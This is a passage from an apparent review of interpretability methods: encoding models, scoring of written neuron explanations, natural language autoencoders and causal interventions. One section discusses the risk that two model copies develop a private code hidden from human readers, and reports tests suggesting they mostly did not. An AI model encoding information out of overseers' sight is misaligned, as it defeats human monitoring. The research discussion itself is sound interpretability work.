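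This objection doesn't apply to the 2026 network of Wang and colleagues, because its targets are sensory signals rather than simulated place cells. But the network doesn't support the path integration account either, because grid-like units still appeared when the researchers removed all movement input. Other design choices had larger effects. When units could both excite and inhibit, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3, and when each unit had a learnable constant input, none passed the test. The sensory signals also varied over distances of 6 to 12 centimetres, which may have influenced the average grid spacing of 25.6 centimetres.

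### Adding one navigational variable at a time

Hardcastle and colleagues (2017) used an encoding model instead of shape scores to classify neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex of mice. They predicted each neuron's firing from the animal's position, heading and speed, and from the phase of a brain rhythm. Leaving out the rhythm, the full model has the form

log(firing rate) = constant + f(position) + g(heading) + h(speed)

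where f, g and h are flexible tuning curves. The researchers fitted a separate model for each variable and kept the one that best predicted held-out data. They then tried adding each remaining variable to it, and accepted an addition only if the held-out prediction improved significantly. A neuron that no model predicted better than its average firing rate remained unclassified. This forward selection classified most of the neurons, whereas earlier shape criteria had left the majority without a label. Many neurons responded to more than one variable.

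Apparently no published study has applied this procedure to the units of an artificial navigation network, so it isn't known how many place-like and grid-like units would pass. The procedure would be easy to run on them, with squared error in place of a model of spikes, and it could change how some are classified. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 when the agent faces north and 0 otherwise. The agent spends a quarter of its time beside the west wall, and it faces north 60% of the time there but only 20% of the time elsewhere. The unit's average activation is then three times as high beside the wall as elsewhere, and its spatial information is 0.21 bits, just above the threshold in the 2026 study. Forward selection would add heading first, because heading predicts the activation perfectly, and would then leave out position, because it can't improve the prediction.

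The method works less well when the variables are nearly redundant, because it may keep whichever one predicts slightly better. Position and heading also change gradually, so the training and test data need to come from separate blocks of time.

Forward selection can show that position matters, but not that a unit's activity forms a grid, because a flexible map fits a lattice and an irregular set of patches equally well. A direct test would use a formula for the lattice, such as a constant plus three equally strong cosine waves whose directions are 60 degrees apart. This formula has only six free parameters: the constant, the strength of the waves, their spacing, their orientation and the two coordinates of one peak. The researcher could fit it to part of the room and predict the unit's activity in the rest, which a map made of separate bins could not do because it would have no data there.

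## Can a written explanation predict when a unit is active?

A written explanation such as "active on dates" can serve as a candidate variable. A reader can predict a unit's activations on a new text by scoring how well each word fits the explanation. Comparing these predictions with the real activations tests the explanation, just as held-out data tests a numerical encoding model. Language models can now write and apply the explanations, so researchers can test hundreds of thousands of units.

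### Simulation scoring

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method for the units of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers used a larger model, GPT-4, as both explainer and simulator. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the steps. The researchers run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and record a unit's activation on every token. They show the explainer examples from the 20 passages with the strongest activations, and it writes a short explanation. The simulator then receives the explanation and some other text, without the real activations, and predicts an activation for each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

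Suppose the explanation is "active on dates" and the test text has five tokens:

| | She | left | in | May | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 7 |

The real activations have an average of 2, so their deviations are −2, −2, −1, 1 and 4. The predictions have an average of 3 and deviations of −3, −3, −3, 5 and 4. The products of the paired deviations add up to 36. The squared deviations add up to 26 for the real series and 68 for the predicted one, so the correlation is 36/√(26 × 68), or 0.86. The R² is −0.04, mainly because the simulator predicted 8 for "May" and the real activation was 3. The correlation ignores errors of scale, and with the best rescaling the predictions would explain about three quarters of the variance.

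Bills and colleagues scored explanations for all 307,200 units. OpenAI, where they worked, reported that over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, gives an average of 0.15. A correlation of 0.15 corresponds to about 2% of a unit's variance. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger networks.

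A unit can score low even if a person could describe what it responds to. The explainer may have missed the pattern, and people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. The simulator may have misapplied a good explanation. The unit may also respond to several unrelated things, which no short sentence can cover. To address this last problem, Bills and colleagues searched for combinations of units that were easier to explain. In layer 10, these combinations averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single units. Part of that gain may not reflect better explanations, because the search adjusted each combination to raise its score.

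### The strongest passages and random text

Many units are active so rarely that random text is a poor test of their explanations. If a unit is active on one token in 10,000, five random 64-token passages together have only a 3% chance of including an active token. If they don't include one, the unit's real activations are constant, so their correlation with the predicted activations is undefined. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored explanations on a mixture of random passages and passages with very strong activations, and the scores were higher than on random passages alone.

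The same explanation can score differently on the strongest passages and on random text. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on years, which make up one token in 1,000, and an activation of 2 on other numbers, which are ten times as common. An explainer shown only the strongest passages writes "active on years", and the simulator applies this perfectly. The correlation is 0.99 on 64-token passages that each contain one year, with other numbers at their usual rate, and 0.85 on a large sample of random text. The score on random text is high even though the explanation covers only one in eleven of the tokens that activate the unit. This is because correlation depends on squared deviations, so one activation of 10 counts far more than several of 2.

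In the data from Bills and colleagues, showing the explainer weaker activations as well lowered the explanations' scores. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) offers guidelines for writing explanations that hold for a broader range of activating text.

An explanation can also fail by predicting activity where there is none. The research group EleutherAI uses the example of a unit that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "active on 'stop'" covers every activation but raises many false alarms. Narrowing it to "active on 'stop' after 'don't'" removes the false alarms but misses the cases after "won't". EleutherAI considers simulation scoring biased in favour of the broad explanation. Passages chosen for their strong activations mostly contain "stop" in the right context, so they rarely reveal the false alarms.

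Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, calculate how easily a test can miss such errors. Suppose a unit is active only on "2000", but the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The test uses the five passages that activate the unit most strongly and five random ones. If one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%. The explanation will therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about one of the two years.

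### Measuring misses and false alarms separately

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. To look for false alarms, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put each one into a sentence. To look for misses, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the unit and checked whether those tokens fitted the explanation.

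Precision is the share of examples fitting the explanation that activate the unit, and recall is the share of activating examples that fit the explanation. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One unit with the explanation "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Explanations paired with random units scored zero on a measure that combines precision and recall, so the real explanations contain information. But they are much less reliable than a correlation of 0.8 suggests. The test is strict, because it counts any activation above zero, however weak, as a response.

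Vague wording makes the scores harder to interpret. More than 30% of the explanations from Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes the question mark. Two simulators could make different predictions from the same explanation and so produce different scores for it, which means a score depends on the simulator as well as the explanation.

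Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations can be used to find units that affect the network's output. They gave the network pairs of prompts, such as sentences that require a number or the capital of a country, and copied the activations of selected units from one prompt to the other. If the units carried the relevant information, the answer should change to match. Units selected by their explanations changed the answer about as often as randomly selected units, except in tasks with numbers, where they changed it somewhat more often. Units selected because their measured activations correlated with the relevant words had much larger effects. The network therefore used units that respond to these words, but the written explanations did not reliably identify them.

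### Explanations that change with the dataset

An explanation can pass a held-out test and still be wrong about text from another source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied 25 units in BERT's last layer. For each unit, they looked at the ten sentences that activated it most strongly in Quora questions, in each of two sets of Wikipedia text, and in novels. For one unit, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one Wikipedia set began with a date and were about historical events, while those from the novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

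On average, each unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. A blind test supported the patterns within each dataset. Two people judged sets of sentences without knowing whether they came from the strongest activations or from a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single units and 82% of the sets for random directions in activation space, compared with 14% of the randomly drawn sets. A clear pattern is therefore not evidence that a unit is a special direction in the layer.

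Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences in one dataset that lie farthest along a given direction are therefore likely to resemble each other, but in another dataset they will be a different kind of sentence. The explanation "questions about songs" could score well on other Quora questions, and testing it on a different dataset would show that it does not generalize.

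### Asking only whether a passage activates the unit

Researchers also write explanations for the features that sparse autoencoders learn. Each feature is inactive on most inputs. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined autoencoders with 4,000 to 128,000 features. Predicting an activation for every token would take a lot of compute for that many features.

Detection scoring takes less compute. A language model reads the explanation and a set of passages, and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. Smaller models can give these yes-or-no answers reliably. But the score doesn't depend on where in the passage the feature is active, or how strongly. If a feature is active on the token "1945", the explanation "passages about the Second World War" may score well even though it points to the wrong words.

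The choice of test passages also matters. Zhang and Wang describe a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. A random test set will probably contain neither, so an explanation that predicts the feature is never active would be right about every passage. Researchers can avoid this by using equal numbers of active and inactive passages, but then false alarms look rarer than they would be in ordinary text. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 1,000, and the model, using the explanation, marks every active passage and 2% of the inactive ones. On a balanced test, the model is right 99% of the time, and 98% of the passages it marks are active. In ordinary text, it would mark about 20 inactive passages for every active one, so only about 5% of the marked passages would be active.

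Atkinson and Feucht describe another test that takes little compute, called SASC, in which a language model writes new text to fit the explanation. The score is the unit's average activation on this text minus its average activation on unrelated text, in standard deviations. In a test on artificial units whose correct descriptions were known, SASC recovered 88% of the descriptions. However, it can't detect an explanation that is too narrow. For example, "active on Wednesday" would score well for a unit that responds to every day of the week.

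An autoencoder's explanations can have a good average score across all features but still fail for much of its activity. Zhang and Wang calculated each feature's share of the total feature activation on an input. The ten most frequently active features together typically accounted for 7.8% of the total, and in some autoencoders for more than 30%. The features with the largest shares were harder to explain than the rest.

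*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises evaluations that compare an explanation only with the inputs that activate a unit most. It proposes having people judge many inputs and correlating their judgements with the unit's activations. The correlation takes into account how strongly the unit activates, which a yes-or-no test ignores.

### Describing a whole activation vector in words

A newer method describes the whole activation vector for one token instead of one unit's activity across many texts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) does this with two copies of the language model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the activation vector in place of an input word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second copy, the reconstructor, predicts the original vector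 from this description alone.

The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another language model. They then trained the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, rewarding descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learned to predict the vectors from those descriptions. The fraction of variance explained (the pooled R² for the layer) was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the second. Because the researchers scaled all the vectors to the same length, this score measures only how well the vectors' directions were reconstructed.

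These figures are much higher than the scores for single units, but like a sparse autoencoder's score, they don't measure prediction from a variable in the world. An explanation such as "active on dates" predicts what a unit will do on text the model hasn't processed yet, while a natural language autoencoder needs the activation vector as input before it can produce a description.

### High scores from poor descriptions

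A description can help reconstruct a vector by quoting the text that produced it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version of the autoencoder that receives the vectors for 12 consecutive tokens and has to reconstruct the last. Its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the original text on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. On held-out documents, a reconstructor that received the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description explained 0.64 of the variance, while the full system explained about 0.8. Most of the system's score could therefore come from repeating recent words, which a researcher could have read in the original text. The quoting didn't seem to harm the system's results on other evaluations.

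The two copies could also develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader can't see. In some early experiments without the first training stage, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the later systems for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

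A readable description may still be false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. If passages about the same dynasty have similar activation vectors, naming the wrong source changes the reconstructor's prediction very little. The researchers deleted claims one at a time and found that removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify the false claims in a single description. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training while the reconstruction score rose.

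Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested descriptions of activations whose expected content was known. The descriptions became more informative as training progressed, although some gains were small. In one classification test, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post, reports less encouraging results. It counts a guess as implausible if, for example, it claims that a baking recipe is about dogs. When the system started with plausible descriptions, training reduced the rate of plausible guesses from 21% to 7.6%. When it started with implausible ones, training raised the rate only from 0.08% to 0.7%. Rewarding accurate reconstruction was not enough to make the descriptions plausible in these experiments, though larger systems may behave differently.

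A good reconstruction can also leave out the part of the activity that interests the researcher. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder trained for one language model lost little explained variance when applied to a lightly retrained version. If the retraining changed only a small part of the variance, explained variance would stay high even if the descriptions omitted the change. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects more broadly that a description may contain enough detail to pick out one vector from many others without explaining what the network is computing.

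Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend relying on the descriptions' general themes more than on specific details, since claims about themes were more often true. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers use the descriptions mainly to form hypotheses, which they then check with other methods. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers later found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language.

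## Does successful prediction show that the network uses the variable?

If an encoding model predicts a unit's activations on new documents from the number that each sentence mentions, this alone does not show that the network represents the number. For the network to represent it, the activations must vary with the number itself rather than something correlated with it, the network rather than the encoding model must have extracted the number, and later layers must use it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas include use in their definition of a representation, under which a pattern of neural activity represents information if its function is to convey that information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour.

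### Where the inference can fail

A variable can predict activations merely because it is correlated with the variable the network tracks. For example, numbers can predict the activations of a unit that tracks sentence length if they are correlated with length. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical experimenter who looks for a brain response to ripeness but shows people only apples that are red when ripe and green when not. With these apples, a response to colour would match ripeness perfectly. The experimenter could separate the two by including a variety that can be green when ripe.

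A flexible encoding model can also perform the network's computation itself, like the regression that identifies objects from pixels. A model given the whole input could predict every unit exactly by copying the network, but its perfect score wouldn't be evidence for any variable over another. The same accuracy would be more informative if it came from a simple function of a single yes-or-no variable, such as whether a sentence is about money.

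An activation may track exactly the right variable and still have no effect on the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, describe a layer with two parts, where one part contains the variable and later layers use only the other. They think this could easily happen in practice, because in a layer with many units some linear combination is likely to match some simple property of the world by chance.

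### Sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality

Pohl and colleagues sort the evidence for a representation into four relations. Let s be the candidate variable, n some other property of the input, and r the activations. H(s) is the entropy of s, the uncertainty about its value in bits, and I(s; r) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing r reduces that uncertainty. A vertical bar means "given". Three of the relations then have formulas:

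sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

Sensitivity is high when the activations r reveal the variable s, and specificity is high when s accounts for most of the variation in r. Invariance is high when n explains little of the variation that s leaves over. The remaining relation, functionality, means that later processes use the information about s in r. This is a causal claim, which mutual information can't establish, so functionality has no such formula.

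Suppose s is 1 when a number is above 50 and 0 otherwise, n is 1 when the sentence is a question and 0 otherwise, and the two are independent and evenly split. A unit whose activation is 2s + n takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, so its entropy is 2 bits, one of which is information about s. Its sensitivity to s is 1 and its specificity is 0.5. Its invariance to n is 0 because the other bit comes entirely from n.

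An encoding model estimates specificity. In this example its R² would be 0.8, not 0.5, because variance gives more weight to the large steps caused by s, while entropy depends only on how often each value occurs. Pohl and colleagues point out that such estimates are lower bounds, since a model that misses part of the relation underestimates specificity. A claim that the activations are more specific to one variable than to another therefore depends on the models capturing both relations fully.

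An encoding model can also test whether a unit is invariant to n, by measuring the unique variance of n. Here adding n would raise R² from 0.8 to 1, so the unit isn't invariant to n. In a deterministic network, a unit with unexplained variation must depend on something else in the input, so the researcher has to test invariance to particular properties.

The framework also handles a unit that is active when two coin flips differ. Neither flip alone predicts the unit's activity. Pohl and colleagues conclude that this unit represents whether the flips differ, and not the result of either flip. Its sensitivity and specificity for that variable are both 1.

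Neither encoding models nor decoding probes measure functionality. Brain researchers sometimes look for it by repeating a stimulus and checking whether variations in neural activity predict variations in the response. When monkeys saw an ambiguous moving figure, for example, activity in a visual area called MT predicted which direction of motion they would report. This test can't be used on a network without randomness, and it can mislead in brains, because a region may carry information about both the stimulus and the response without causing the response. Pohl and colleagues therefore particularly value direct interventions. In one experiment, researchers stimulated MT neurons tuned to a given direction, and the monkeys' reports shifted towards that direction.

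### A definition of a world model

Li and colleagues propose a definition for a related claim, that a network has learned a "world model". Let w be the state of the world, z the activations of a layer when the network observes it, and m a simplified description of the world, such as a robot's position on a floor plan. The layer contains a world model if

m = φ(w) = g(z)

where φ and g both come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. In practice, the equality only has to hold approximately. Without the restriction to simple functions, the definition would be empty, because any function of the activations is also some function of the world.

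Further conditions rule out trivial cases. A world model is learned only if no equally simple function of the input gives m. This condition can be hard to meet, because simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of some facts about the world, including geography. A world model is emergent only if no simple function of the output gives m. For example, if a network's task is to judge the sentiment of a text, finding sentiment in its middle layers would not count, because the output already gives it.

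A world model is causal if m predicts some aspect of the output, and causally complete if m determines the whole output. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a 2017 network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing that unit at one value made the network write positive text, and fixing it at another made the text negative. The unit controlled the sentiment, but it didn't determine which character came next.

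The function g is a decoding probe, so this definition corresponds mostly to sensitivity, with functionality added in the causal version. It has no condition on specificity, which an encoding score measures, so a variable that accounts for 1% of a layer's variance can still be a causally complete world model. The framework of Pohl and colleagues has no counterpart to the definition's learned and emergent conditions, so by its measures a network's raw input can be highly sensitive to a variable that the network has done nothing to extract.

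### Explained variance and importance

If specificity isn't necessary for use, ranking variables by explained variance may not reflect their importance to the network. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network trained to classify two independent features of its input, an easy one that is a linear function of the input and a hard one that is highly nonlinear. It classified both perfectly on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The final step was the same kind of linear classification for both, so an encoding model would score the easy feature about ten times higher even though the two did equivalent jobs.

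Part of the gap came from the order of learning. Networks tend to learn simple features earlier, and features learned earlier take up more variance. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Another part arose because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that leave different intermediate results. The regression explained more of the activity when the researchers added variables for these intermediate results. An encoding model that receives only the feature's final value can therefore underestimate how much of the layer helps compute it.

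*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reported the original experiments, notes that sparse autoencoders also minimise squared error. They too may favour high-variance features and neglect others that matter to the computation.

Variance is still the right measure for a researcher who wants to know what makes a layer's activations differ between inputs. A high encoding score shows that a variable accounts for much of that difference, even when the network's current output depends on something else. In the same experiments, the features that dominated a layer also influenced which features the network later used in a new classification task.

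A network with two units is enough to show the disagreement. Let a and b be independent variables that are each −1 or 1 equally often, and let

u₁ = 10a + b

u₂ = 10a − b

output = u₁ − u₂ = 2b

Each unit has a variance of 101, of which a contributes 100. An encoding model that predicts each unit from a alone has an R² of 0.99, and one that uses b alone has an R² of 0.01. Scaling the units to equal variance wouldn't change this, since their variances are already equal. Removing everything that a contributes leaves the units as b and −b and doesn't change the output, while removing everything that b contributes makes the output always 0. So although both units mainly follow a, as the encoding model shows, the network's output depends entirely on b.

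### Equal similarity scores from different units

Summary scores can miss more than low-variance directions. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small image networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. For some of the networks, they added a training penalty that pushed hidden units to specialise in particular digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. They then compared 20 specialised networks with 20 ordinary ones.

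They used three common measures of similarity. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how different the activations are for every pair of inputs, then checks whether the same pairs differ most in both networks. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares networks using a related table of similarities between inputs. Procrustes analysis rotates one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible.

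| Similarity to ordinary networks | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Encoding-manifold similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the differences in the first three rows was statistically significant, although the units had changed considerably. Their tuning was sharper, and units that responded most strongly to the same digit had stronger links with each other. The specialised networks were also slightly worse at recognising heavily blurred digits (28.2% accuracy compared with 31.8%).

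The "encoding manifold" in the last row is a map in which each unit is a point, and units with similar responses across all the stimuli lie close together. The units may form separate clusters or a continuous spread. The map is not an encoding model, because it involves no named variable and no function fitted to predict activations from one. Bertram and colleagues compare two such maps by how well the distances between points in one can match those in the other.

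This measure could be expected to detect the change because the added penalty was designed to cluster the units. The more useful finding is that the other measures missed it. They depend mainly on relations between inputs, which different sets of units can reproduce, much as a pooled R² stays the same when the layer's axes rotate. Separate encoding scores or tuning curves for each unit would be more likely to reveal such a difference. Bertram and colleagues don't claim that the encoding manifold identifies the units that cause an output, so it doesn't replace an intervention either.

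### Changing the variable inside the network

A fitted encoding model can also be the basis for a causal test. Suppose the model predicts the activation vector ĥ(x) for each value x of the variable. The researcher chooses an input where the variable is x and a different value x′, and writes down how the output should change if later layers use the variable. The researcher then replaces the actual activations h with

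h + ĥ(x′) − ĥ(x)

and runs the rest of the network. This edit changes the part of the activations that the encoding model attributes to the variable and keeps the rest.

In the two-unit network, the encoding model for b predicts activations of b and −b. An input with a = 1 and b = −1 gives activations of 9 and 11 and an output of −2. Changing b to 1 adds 2 to the first activation and subtracts 2 from the second, so they become 11 and 9 and the output becomes 2, as predicted. The encoding model for a predicts 10a for both units. Changing a from 1 to −1 subtracts 20 from each activation, and the output doesn't change.

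If the researcher doesn't state the prediction in advance, almost any change in the output can look like a success. The prediction should also differ from what other explanations would imply. Suppose an encoding model predicts activations from numbers, but the layer tracks sentence length, which is correlated with the numbers. Editing the "number" from 20 to 80 will make the layer behave as if the sentence were longer. If the researcher checks only whether the output changes, the test will seem to confirm that the layer represents the number. Asking the network to add 5 to the number would distinguish the two explanations, because the edit should change the answer from 25 to 85 only if the layer represents the number.

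Controls can rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have had the same effect. The researcher can make equally large edits in random directions, repeat the procedure with an encoding model fitted to shuffled values, and check that outputs unrelated to the variable stay the same.

Researchers can instead replace the whole vector with the encoding model's prediction, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with the number helix. This is a stricter test of whether the formula is sufficient, but it also discards everything else in the vector. In the two-unit network, replacing the activations with the prediction for b = 1 gives 1 and −1. The output is still correct, although no real input produces activations anywhere near those values.

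### Activations that no input produces

Interventions often create such unnatural activations. In the two-unit network, suppose a researcher copies only u₁ from an input with a = 1 and b = 1 into one with a = −1 and b = 1. The units are now 11 and −11, and the output is 22, although real inputs only give −2 or 2. The edit has broken the cancellation that normally keeps a out of the output. But the researcher might conclude that a strongly affects the output, because a is the only variable that differs between the inputs.

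Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that copying single coordinates from one activation to another will eventually produce unnatural activations for almost any arrangement of the natural ones. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the horizontal position of the point (1, 0) with the vertical position of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. An edit based on an encoding model can avoid this error because it moves all the coordinates together along the fitted curve, but it can still combine the variable's new value with other properties that never accompany it.

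The researchers also tested three common kinds of intervention on trained networks, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. Grant and colleagues consider this shift harmless if it has no effect on the computation being studied, for instance because the next layer's weights cancel it. The shift is harmful if it activates a pathway that natural inputs don't use. The output may then match the researcher's prediction even though the network normally produces it in another way. An intervention can also change the network's behaviour in situations that the researcher didn't test.

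Which pathway an edit uses matters for explaining a network's normal behaviour, but may not matter for steering it. Edits can't always stay close to natural activations, because separating two variables that always occur together requires a combination the network has never produced. Li and colleagues recommend testing causal claims outside the set of natural activations. A reasonable compromise is to use small edits where possible, measure how far the edited vectors lie from natural ones, and check whether the effect holds across edits of different sizes. When Grant and colleagues penalised unnatural activations while training one intervention method on a language model with 7 billion parameters, the edited activations became more natural and the interventions remained as accurate.

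### Backup pathways

An intervention may also leave the output unchanged even when the network uses the variable. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that a brain region may not lie on every causal path from input to output, and the same is true of a layer or group of units in an artificial network.

Suppose a connection that bypasses the two units also carries b, and the network answers "yes" when u₁ − u₂ + b is positive. If b is 1, the sum is 3 and the answer is "yes". Removing b from the two units leaves a sum of 1, so the answer doesn't change. Inserting b = −1 into them gives −2 + 1 = −1, and the answer becomes "no". This second edit shows that b in the two units can affect the answer, which removing it did not show. If the bypass carried 3b instead, inserting b = −1 wouldn't change the answer either, because the sum would be −2 + 3 = 1.

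A null result therefore means that the edited activations weren't necessary for the output under those conditions. To test whether another pathway compensated for the edit, the researcher can edit several pathways at once. In transformers, later layers may also read and rewrite the same information, so Li and colleagues warn that an effective intervention may have to edit activations in several layers.

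### Spatial layouts in text-only models

*Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026) combines reading out a variable with a causal test, but the two parts don't quite test the same thing. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model has a plan of a picture's layout before it writes any code. They asked eight models trained only on text and code to write programs that draw subjects such as a sitting cat or a traffic light on a 24-by-24-pixel grid.

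The researchers recorded the activations on each prompt and used a linear decoding probe to predict how often the model would draw in each of 36 regions, averaged over repeated attempts. A prompt's words already suggest a layout, so they compared the probe with a regression on the words alone. The activations predicted the layout better than the words did in all eight models, by an average of 0.16 in R².

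For two of the models, GLM-4 32B and Gemma 2 27B, the researchers then split the layout into a shared part, the average layout drawn by the other seven models, and a part specific to the model. The probe predicted the shared part with an R² of 0.55 for GLM-4 and 0.57 for Gemma 2, compared with 0.29 from the words. It explained essentially none of the specific part (R² of 0.005 and −0.005), even though each model's drawings were consistent enough to allow a score of about 0.9. The probe therefore recovered the layout that the prompt implies, not a plan for the model's own drawing. However, a linear probe fitted to about 145 prompts could still miss a weak or nonlinear plan.

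For the causal test, the researchers stopped each program after its first drawing command, added the model's own next command, either unchanged or with new coordinates, and let the model continue. When the picture would have been complete, moving the shape to an area the model had left empty raised the rate of further drawing from 43.8% to 84.6% for GLM-4 and from 2.5% to 41.2% for Gemma 2. Smaller moves had smaller effects.

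Nedungadi and colleagues conclude that the models keep track of the picture as they draw and don't just carry out a fixed plan. The test supports the claim about tracking, because only the coordinates had changed, but it is weaker evidence against a plan. By the researchers' own reasoning, a model with a plan would treat a displaced shape as an error to correct, and that could also lead to more drawing. The positions of the new shapes are more informative, but the models differed. Gemma 2 tended to draw new shapes where the displaced one had been, while GLM-4 did not.

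The edit also changed the code that the model reads, not its activations. As the researchers acknowledge, it can't show that the decoded layout influences the drawing. To test that, they could fit an encoding model from layouts to activations and use it to edit the activations before the model writes any code, moving the sun in the encoded layout from left to right. If later layers use that layout, the program should draw the sun on the right without changing its colour or the rest of the scene.
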